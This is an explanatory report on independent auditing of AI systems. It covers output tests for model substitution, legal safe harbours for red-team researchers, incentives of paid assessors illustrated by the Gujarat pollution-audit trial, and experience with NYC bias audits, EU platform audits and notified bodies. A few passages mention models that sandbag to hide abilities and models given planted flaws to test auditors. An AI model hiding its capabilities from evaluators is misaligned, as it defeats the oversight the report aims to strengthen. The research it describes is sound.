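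Without special hardware, an assessor can compare outputs. Identical models can word their answers differently, as the Feynman experiment showed, so the assessor has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the audited model, asked 1,000 times to name a colour, says "blue" 60% of the time, while the public service says it 52% of the time. The margin of error on this 8-point gap is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) = 0.043

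The gap is well outside the margin, so something differs, but it may only be the system prompt or a fault at the hosting company. The assessor would have to rule those out before accusing anyone of switching models.

A comparison that finds no difference is weaker evidence. If a changed model misbehaves on only one request in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 10% chance of including one that triggers the misbehaviour. A company that recognised the assessor's account could also send the assessor's requests to the audited model and everyone else's to a different one. The assessor should therefore use ordinary customer accounts, and also needs reliable access to the audited model for comparison. Output tests can catch a careless substitution cheaply, but only attestation or a proof is much use against a company determined to hide one.

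### Testing without an invitation

All of these arrangements need the developer's cooperation, except sending ordinary requests to the public product. Researchers who test the product this way without an invitation may break the terms of service, because a test of a model's safeguards can look exactly like an attempt to misuse it. The developer could close their accounts or sue them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers in advance and giving anyone suspended a fair appeal. Promises like these had more often covered conventional security research,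 such as finding a way into another user's account. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its terms to cover some research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear.

Longpre and a larger group went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposing a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security flaws and protect the people who submit them, and a central body to pass reports on to other affected developers. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling only one company may leave the rest exposed.

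The main objection is that a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues also warn against creating a liability gap, in which a protected test harms someone and nobody has to pay. They would protect only good-faith work that follows established best practice. Clear conditions would help, such as requiring researchers to stop once the flaw is evident, report it privately and not publish dangerous output.

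Those conditions work better in court than in an automated system that suspends accounts, because researchers and criminals send it the same requests. Registering researchers in advance helps tell them apart but can exclude people without a university affiliation. Anyone can appeal a suspension, but researchers lose access while they wait. In either case, someone other than the company should decide disputes about good faith, because the company could otherwise withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. The company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors or third parties whose data a test exposes.

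### What a second assessor could rerun

| Arrangement | What someone has to keep | What a second assessor could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research interface | The model version, its settings and the questions | Repeat the test if the developer grants the same permissions |
| Review on the premises | The files and a working copy of the model | Return to the offices and examine whatever the developer still shows |
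| Secure enclave | The weights, questions and software | Rerun the same test and use the hashes to confirm that nothing has changed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof, the commitment and the test texts | Check the original score without the developer's help |
| Uninvited test of a public product | The prompts and answers | Repeat the test until the product changes |

Enclaves are the best of these for an exact rerun. The assessor controls the machine's workload, so the answers cannot vary with other customers' traffic. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result more credible but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave would expose both the model and the test.

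The enclave deletes its contents when it shuts down, so an evaluation can be rerun only if the developer has kept the weights, the assessor has kept the questions, and both agree to use them again. A zero-knowledge proof can still be checked after the developer has deleted the model, but the second assessor cannot use it to test the model on new questions.

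## Who chooses and pays the assessor: the theory and a field experiment

An assessor that wants a company's business next year has a reason to go easy on the company this year, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The best evidence that this matters comes from a randomized trial in India, where changing who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. AI regulators could copy most of those changes. The checking would be the hardest to copy, because a second team can re-measure a factory's smoke far more cheaply than it can judge whether a frontier model is safe.

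### What a bad report costs an assessor

Suppose a developer pays an assessor a flat $1 million a year, of which $200,000 is profit. After a clean report, there is a 10% chance that the developer hires someone else next year. After a bad report, the chance is 50%. If all later reports are clean, a client that stays for the next audit will stay for ten on average, so the assessor's expected future profit from this client is:

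After a clean report: 0.9 × 10 × $200,000 = $1.8 million

After a bad report: 0.5 × 10 × $200,000 = $1.0 million

The bad report costs the assessor $800,000, or four years' profit. Illinois and California ban fees that depend on the result, but those bans do not affect this loss.

The assessor also risks a penalty if it hides a fault and someone finds out. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $16 million to outweigh the $800,000. If the chance is 20%, it has to exceed only $4 million. Small laboratories could not pay either sum, so checking their work more often is a better deterrent than threatening them with large fines.

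Many assessors are small, which makes them more vulnerable to financial dependence on the AI companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An assessor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay under 15%, which is hard to achieve with so few frontier developers.

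Refusing payment does not solve the problem, because an unpaid assessor still depends on the developer for future access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this criticism of AEF-1, a set of independence rules for outside AI evaluators.

### Letting licensed assessors compete

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that companies choose and pay their own overseers, under government supervision. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such overseers would regulate. The scheme has four steps:

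1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as hiring without unjustified differences between groups.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every AI company must buy the services of one of them, and may switch to another.
4. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

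Besides assessing, these private regulators could set technical requirements and collect fines. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments cannot develop the necessary testing technology themselves, and that a market would attract investors and engineers to it. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because the licence would require the same outcome from all of them.

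That works only if the government can measure the outcome. For hiring tools, it could take a random sample of the products each regulator had approved and measure the gap between men and women. A regulator whose clients often exceeded the limit would lose its licence.

The outcome in Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models is much harder to measure. A group of experts would decide whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that nobody can use a model to make biological weapons. As long as no attack happens, a strict regulator and a lenient one have the same record. The developer choosing between them can see that one is cheaper and quicker, but the government may see no difference.

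AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to licensed verification organizations for this reason. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded US oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. But they expect rival regulators to expose some of the cheating, and they think a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies.

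This advantage holds for hiring tools, which many vendors sell, but mostly disappears for frontier models, because the government would have about as many regulators to watch as developers. Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. Connecticut will still try a small version. AI Frontiers reports that a law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and that their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them.

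The way the government pays the regulators could change their incentives. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, built a game-theory model in which each regulator decides whether to invest in detecting unsafe behaviour, and AI companies observe that choice before deciding whether to cut corners. A careful regulator loses 1 unit per company before any government payment, and a careless one breaks even but detects nothing. The government can add a payment, g, in three ways:

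- It can pay every regulator the same. The careful one then earns g − 1 and the careless one earns g, so carelessness still pays better.
- It can pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught. But if careful regulators deter companies from cutting corners, there is nobody left to catch, and they earn −1 against the careless regulator's 0.
- It can pay everyone except regulators that missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The careful one earns g − 1 and the careless one, whose clients do cut corners, earns nothing. Careful work pays if g is more than 1.

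Bova and colleagues recommend the last option, which requires the government to notice what the regulators miss. If it notices only a fraction q of the failures, a careless regulator still earns (1 − q) × g on average, and careful work is more profitable only if q × g is more than 1. If the government notices one failure in five, the payment has to be more than five times the extra cost of careful work. The threat of losing a valuable licence could make up part of that amount.

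### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factories choose and pay private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

As safeguards, the system required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, when auditing a typical textile plant should have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

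Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in two industrial regions. They randomly picked about half of the plants for the new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- **Choice.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
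- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

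Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the two systems:

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks for airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
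| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% of plants were over it. The auditors had evidently picked numbers low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible. The new system greatly reduced this practice but did not end it.

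Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working in the second year had clients under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

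About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting. A few extreme readings account for part of the difference, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

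The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants only slightly over it.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution levels under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests it helped, but this comparison relies on timing rather than random assignment. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher fee and do no more work if nobody re-checked their readings, and plants that still chose their own auditors could keep looking for lenient ones even if someone else paid.

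They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to show the long-run effect, since the people doing the re-checks could eventually collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

A developer that can replace its assessor has the same power over it as Gujarat's factories had over their auditors, and AI assessors are probably susceptible to that pressure too. But the 29% rate of false reports does not carry over to AI, because some of Gujarat's auditors were selling paperwork for less than the cost of the measurements, whereas many AI evaluators publish research under their own names and have a reputation to lose. Their bias is more likely to appear in what they choose to test, how hard they push the model, and how they word a doubtful result.

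Those choices are difficult to re-check. A pollution reading is easier, because it is a single number with a legal limit and another team can take it again with the same equipment a few days later. A regulator could re-check hiring tools in a similar way by picking one audited tool in five, having a second laboratory submit 2,000 applications, and comparing the gaps the two laboratories found. If the first laboratory had reported a gap of 0.04 and the second found 0.09, the regulator would have good reason to ask for the first laboratory's records.

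Honest assessors can disagree about a frontier model's safety, so a bonus for accuracy might only reward assessors for guessing what the re-checker would conclude. A regulator can still re-check the factual parts. A second team could take a random fifth of the first team's findings and check, for example, whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether the published scores match the logs.

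For the rest, a regulator could test the assessors themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In AI, this would mean giving an assessor a model with a planted flaw, as in the auditing games, without saying it was a test. An assessor that missed most planted flaws would not deserve much trust when it reported finding nothing. But a developer would have to help disguise the model.

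Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but mainly lacked a reason to do it honestly. AI assessors may miss a hidden ability even when they do their best, as the sandbagging experiment showed. Better incentives cannot fix that directly, but over time they could give assessors a reason to invest in better methods.

### Cutting ties to the industry

A ban on shareholdings removes an obvious conflict of interest, because an assessor who owns part of a developer loses money when a bad report lowers the developer's value. But the conflict in Gujarat came from ordinary audit fees, which these bans allow.

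Such rules can also leave gaps. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman's invented example is a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, starts an evaluation organization with money from their father's charity, and receives a job offer from her while evaluating her company. A few more sentences in the rules could close most of these gaps, but the developer could still refuse the next evaluation.

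The main argument against strict rules is that they would exclude the few people competent to do the work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects that some of the experts needed would have to come from frontier AI companies and might still have a financial interest in them. It suggests requiring them to sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off an assessor's board, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice.

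Qualified assessors are scarce. Hadfield and Clark note that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a well-known evaluator of frontier models, previously worked at OpenAI. A rule against former employees would have excluded her. But scarcity is a better reason to admit people from industry than to let them return to it whenever they like.

A sensible compromise would let recent employees advise on narrow technical questions but bar them from leading the audit or signing the report. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the client and wait perhaps a year before working for it. The audit body might have to pay more to recruit people on those terms.

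### Changing who hires the assessor

Mandatory rotation reduces the value of keeping any one client. In the earlier example, if the assessor could serve a developer for at most three years, a bad report in the first year would cost it about $150,000 in expected profit instead of $800,000. But Gujarat had a three-year limit when nearly a third of readings were false. Plants still chose their next auditor, and a reputation for leniency still attracted other plants. Rotation is also expensive for frontier AI because each new assessor has to learn how the developer's systems work.

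Several organizations want assessors to have funding that doesn't come from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body to accredit and fund assessors. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors and governments to support the market with grants and competitions. Both ideas would help small assessors survive without a developer's money. But if developers could still choose among the assessors, each assessor would want to be chosen, so pooled funding alone would leave much of the conflict of interest in place.

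The source of pooled funding also matters. Donors can have stakes in AI companies, which is another of Bak-Coleman's complaints about AEF-1, and legislators can cut a public budget when developers lobby them. A compulsory levy on developers seems better than donations or public funding, provided no developer can withhold its share from an assessor it dislikes.

Assignment by a regulator has the strongest support from the trial, although only as part of the package of reforms tested together. It would need some changes for frontier AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing much the same work, but a specialist in biological weapons cannot replace one in cybersecurity, so the regulator would have to match assessors to the job and use a lottery only where several were suitable. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.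 The developer could object to an assessor by showing a conflict of interest. The assessor would need a legal right of access, because the developer could otherwise punish it by withholding information.

A regulator might still assign weak assessors or favour friendly ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists a proposal to have a single independent or semi-independent body do all the testing. This would end shopping for a lenient assessor, but there would be no rival to catch the body's mistakes. The Center also warns that a poorly designed scheme could overlook the most consequential ways an AI system causes harm. Even an independent assessor could miss these if its instructions leave them out.

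AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, which gives it a reason to be accurate that a paid certifier lacks. This should work fairly well for hiring tools, where claims would be moderate in size and common enough to learn from. It is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because there are no past claims from which to set the price. An insurer also cannot lose more than its capital, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would cost ten times that amount from one that would cost a thousand times.

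### Evaluators inside the company

Leading AI companies have called for outside organizations to embed evaluators at the companies' premises. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that welcomes the idea and sets conditions for it. The evaluators must keep editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. Frontier developers may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings.

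Embedding evaluators could improve access, since someone who is there every week can notice things that no document mentions. But it may also worsen the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their trial gives some reason for hope, because the same audit firms became more honest when the incentives changed. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

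The letter's minimum conditions for independence still let the developer choose and pay its evaluators, a power Gujarat's factories also had. The AI Evaluator Forum also asks companies to embed several organizations and let them report where they disagree. This could partly replace re-checks, because a lenient evaluator would have to explain why another evaluator with the same access found a problem. It would work much better if the evaluators wrote down their conclusions before comparing them and a regulator chose at least one of the evaluators.

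## What happened where outside audits were already required

Laws that already require outside audits have had mixed results. Few employers in New York City have published the bias audits the city requires for hiring software. Nearly all large online platforms in the EU publish their yearly audits, but on the hardest questions the auditors have mostly checked paperwork. The EU tightened its rules for assessors of medical devices after a breast implant scandal, but then had too few assessors to apply them on time.

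This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. These laws had no randomly chosen comparison groups, so it is hard to say what would have happened without them.

### New York's bias audit

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began in July 2023.

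The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

impact ratio = rate for the group / rate for the group with the highest rate

For a tool that selects candidates, the rate is the share of the group that it selects. For a tool that gives scores, it is the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. Take the hiring tool from earlier, with average scores of 0.52 for women and 0.61 for men, and suppose that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, about 411 women and 589 men would score above the median:

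0.411 / 0.589 = 0.70

US regulators use the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The hiring tool's ratio is 0.70, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two, where the groups can be very small. In the city's example, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids meaningless numbers but often excludes Indigenous applicants from the audit.

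Under New York City's rules, an auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and does not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department does not approve auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own tool. The company can therefore choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

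### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to applicants. The sample came mostly from companies that hire graduates of Cornell University, so it may not represent employers of lower-paid workers.

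The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may use them in a way that the law does not cover. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers buy the same tool and only one gives its score the most weight, only that employer needs an audit, but an outsider cannot see how much weight either one gives the score.

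An employer may also have posted its audit somewhere obscure, or still be looking for an auditor. Or it may be withholding its audit, which would be a violation. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They wrote to employers to check their findings, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

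One employer replied that it uses AI hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law can therefore change what employers do without producing an audit. This helps applicants only if the people who replace the software are fairer than it was, which no bias audit measures.

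Employers also have a reason to publish only good results. A ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

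That contrast is less damning than it looks. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied a larger set of 116 published audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of the reports would contain one:

1 − (1 − 0.023)^30 = 0.50

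An auditor who says most tools violate the rule may mean that most have at least one low ratio, which is roughly what the published audits show. Auditors' accounts of unpublished reports are better evidence that employers hide bad results, though nobody knows how many do.

### What the audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours locating the 116 audits. They found serious problems even in audits that followed the rules.

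The most common was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. The city's example shows how much this can matter. A tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, for a ratio of 0.98, but it also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were women, the ratio would depend on how many of them the tool selected:

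None selected: (555 / 1,431) / (667 / 1,390) = 0.81

All selected: (805 / 1,431) / (667 / 1,390) = 1.17

With this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. That figure assumes that all the applicants whose details are unknown belong to one group, which is unlikely. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by also publishing the selection rate among these applicants.

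The median is also a poor cut-off for tools that give scores, because employers often interview far fewer than half of applicants. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool reduced the gap between men's and women's average scores to 0.05. On the same assumptions as before, the impact ratio at the median would be 0.82, just above four-fifths. But if an employer interviewed only the top tenth, the ratio would be about 0.64.

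Other audits had little connection to the employer's own hiring. The rules let several employers pool their data, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the test did not measure the hiring tool.

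Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, and their paper *Auditing Work* concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues also blame industry lobbying for narrowing the law until most companies considered their tools exempt. The sample is small, some auditors declined to take part, and some of the researchers' own organisations had commented on the rules while the city was drafting them. But Gerchick and colleagues found many of the same problems in the audits themselves.

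### Enforcement in New York

The city depends mainly on complaints to find violations, although applicants rarely know enough to complain. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about these tools never reached the department (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

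The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither check covered employers that hadn't published any.

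The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had testified to the City Council that its approach was "education-first". It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, but refused to look proactively for violations or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's company, DCI, sells bias audits and would gain from tougher enforcement, but their account of these refusals is specific and easy to check.

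This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) warned companies that the department had a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. A bill introduced in 2026 would add an office to handle complaints about AI. More staff would help the city check the audits it can see, but to find the missing ones, it would also have to ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

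### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to data and premises. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it related consulting in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row, and the fee must not depend on the result.

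Most of the auditors are accounting or consulting firms. EY audited Meta and KPMG audited TikTok (Solarova and Pecher, 2026), and BDO audited X in 2025. Almost every platform publishes its report. Of the 23 services due for an audit in the second round, in late 2025, only Temu and XNXX had not published theirs by early December (Gjorgjiev, 2026).

Of the other 21 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion. That sounds alarming, but one failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. KPMG (2026) counted the opinions on individual obligations:

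| Opinion | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

At the second-round rate, a platform with 50 audited obligations would fail three of them. KPMG describes the change as steady improvement. But KPMG audits platforms itself, and platforms could have produced the same numbers by learning what their auditors wanted to see.

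Under the EU's audit rules, as reproduced by Eurlexa, a positive opinion means that the auditor has "a reasonable level of assurance" that the platform complied. The platform supplies the benchmarks for judging compliance, and an auditor with reservations about them can give a "positive with comments" opinion. This resembles the Illinois arrangement, in which the developer writes much of the standard for its own audit. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) does call it useful that some platforms disclosed their benchmarks, because readers can then judge whether the benchmarks were too easy.

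Platforms' most important obligations are to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which range from illegal content to harm to elections. These obligations are also the hardest to audit. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, asking whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A video platform could pass by recording that its recommendations might harm teenagers and listing a filter as the remedy, even if the auditor never measured what teenagers saw.

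The auditors had some excuse, because the law was unclear about how to evaluate compliance. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) discuss the strengths and weaknesses of quantitative and qualitative methods for these audits. No single test could cover risks as different as election interference and gender-based violence, and a cautious auditor would rather confirm that a document exists than certify that an election was safe. Solarova and Pecher looked at narrower duties, such as the ban on using profiling to target advertising at minors, and write that little is known about whether current audits ensure compliance. Those duties would be easier to test directly, for example by creating accounts for fictional teenagers and recording the advertisements they receive.

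In the first round, X was the only platform to receive negative opinions on systemic risk. The European Commission had opened an investigation into X in December 2023, about a year before the first audits came out, so the audits did not prompt it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million after finding that its blue checkmarks misled users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last two faults made it harder for outsiders to check the platform. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to access data.

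### Breast implants and the shortage of notified bodies

The EU has used notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that several hundred thousand women received, and filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

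A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. The court's 2017 judgment records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to do so only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. An assessor could therefore follow the rules and still miss a fraud for years, because a company that hid the evidence would not trigger the duty to investigate. The AI Act's rule on access to a model's parameters has a similar weakness.

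The EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2017, and it began to apply in May 2021. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, and test samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Every notified body also had to apply for designation again, and experts from the Commission and other member states helped examine the applicants.

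There had been about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s. About 20 had a new designation when the regulation took effect, and 36 had one by January 2023. In a proposal that month, the Commission reported how far behind they were:

| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024 | about 21,400 |
| Applications under the new rules by October 2022 | 8,120 |
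| Certificates issued under the new rules by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| Certificates expected by May 2024 at the same pace | about 7,000 |

To prevent device shortages, the EU extended the deadline from May 2024 to December 2027 for the riskier devices and December 2028 for the rest. Devices that the reform was meant to subject to closer examination can therefore stay on sale for years under old certificates.

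The delays had other causes besides stricter rules. British notified bodies lost their EU status after Brexit, the pandemic disrupted inspections, and many manufacturers applied late. The figures measure delay, not safety, so a slow regime that catches another case like PIP could still be worth having. But the EU made assessors requalify while thousands of manufacturers needed them. A government that requires AI assessments by a fixed date could cause the same kind of queue.

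### Take-up, quality, capacity and enforcement

| | New York hiring tools | Large EU platforms | EU medical devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-up | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit in late 2023 | 21 of 23 services had published by early December 2025 | High, because the riskier devices need a certificate before sale |
| Quality | Simple ratios, often with missing data | Many specific duties checked, but mostly procedures on systemic risk | Earlier assessments missed the PIP fraud; the new rules require surprise visits and tests |
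| Capacity | 11 known auditors; some employers may have had trouble finding one | Enough for nearly all services to publish | 36 notified bodies for 8,120 applications |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1,500 a day; very few complaints | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | No valid certificate, no sale |

The clearest difference is in take-up, most likely because of who decides whether the law applies. The Commission publishes a list of designated platforms, so anyone can notice a missing report. A New York employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to tell anyone. The size of the fines must matter too, but a large fine would not help much if the regulator could not tell who needed an audit.

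AI laws could fail in the same way. A vendor may decide that its hiring tool does not materially influence decisions and is therefore exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules, which is much the same judgement a New York employer makes. Thresholds based on revenue and computing power leave less room for interpretation, though outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a developer used. A regulator could check some of these exemption claims if companies recorded in a public register that they use a tool and why they consider it exempt.

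High take-up did not guarantee good audits. The platforms had well-paid auditors with legal access to their data, and PIP had an assessor that returned for ten years, yet both relied heavily on documents prepared by the companies they assessed. New York's auditors at least had to calculate a result, although often from poor data. A better rule would require assessors to take a specified measurement where a good one exists.

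### Could an outsider have reproduced any of these audits?

The published material was not enough to fully reproduce a typical audit under any of these laws. In New York, readers can check the arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues did so and found reports in which the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. They also found that 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require.

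To go further, an outsider would need the anonymised records of individual applicants, the version of the tool and the auditor's rules for excluding data. The audits rarely give these, and most do not state what access the auditor had. Some employers also overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues dropped one report from their study because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. Their analysis is much easier to reproduce than the audits, since they published their data and code.

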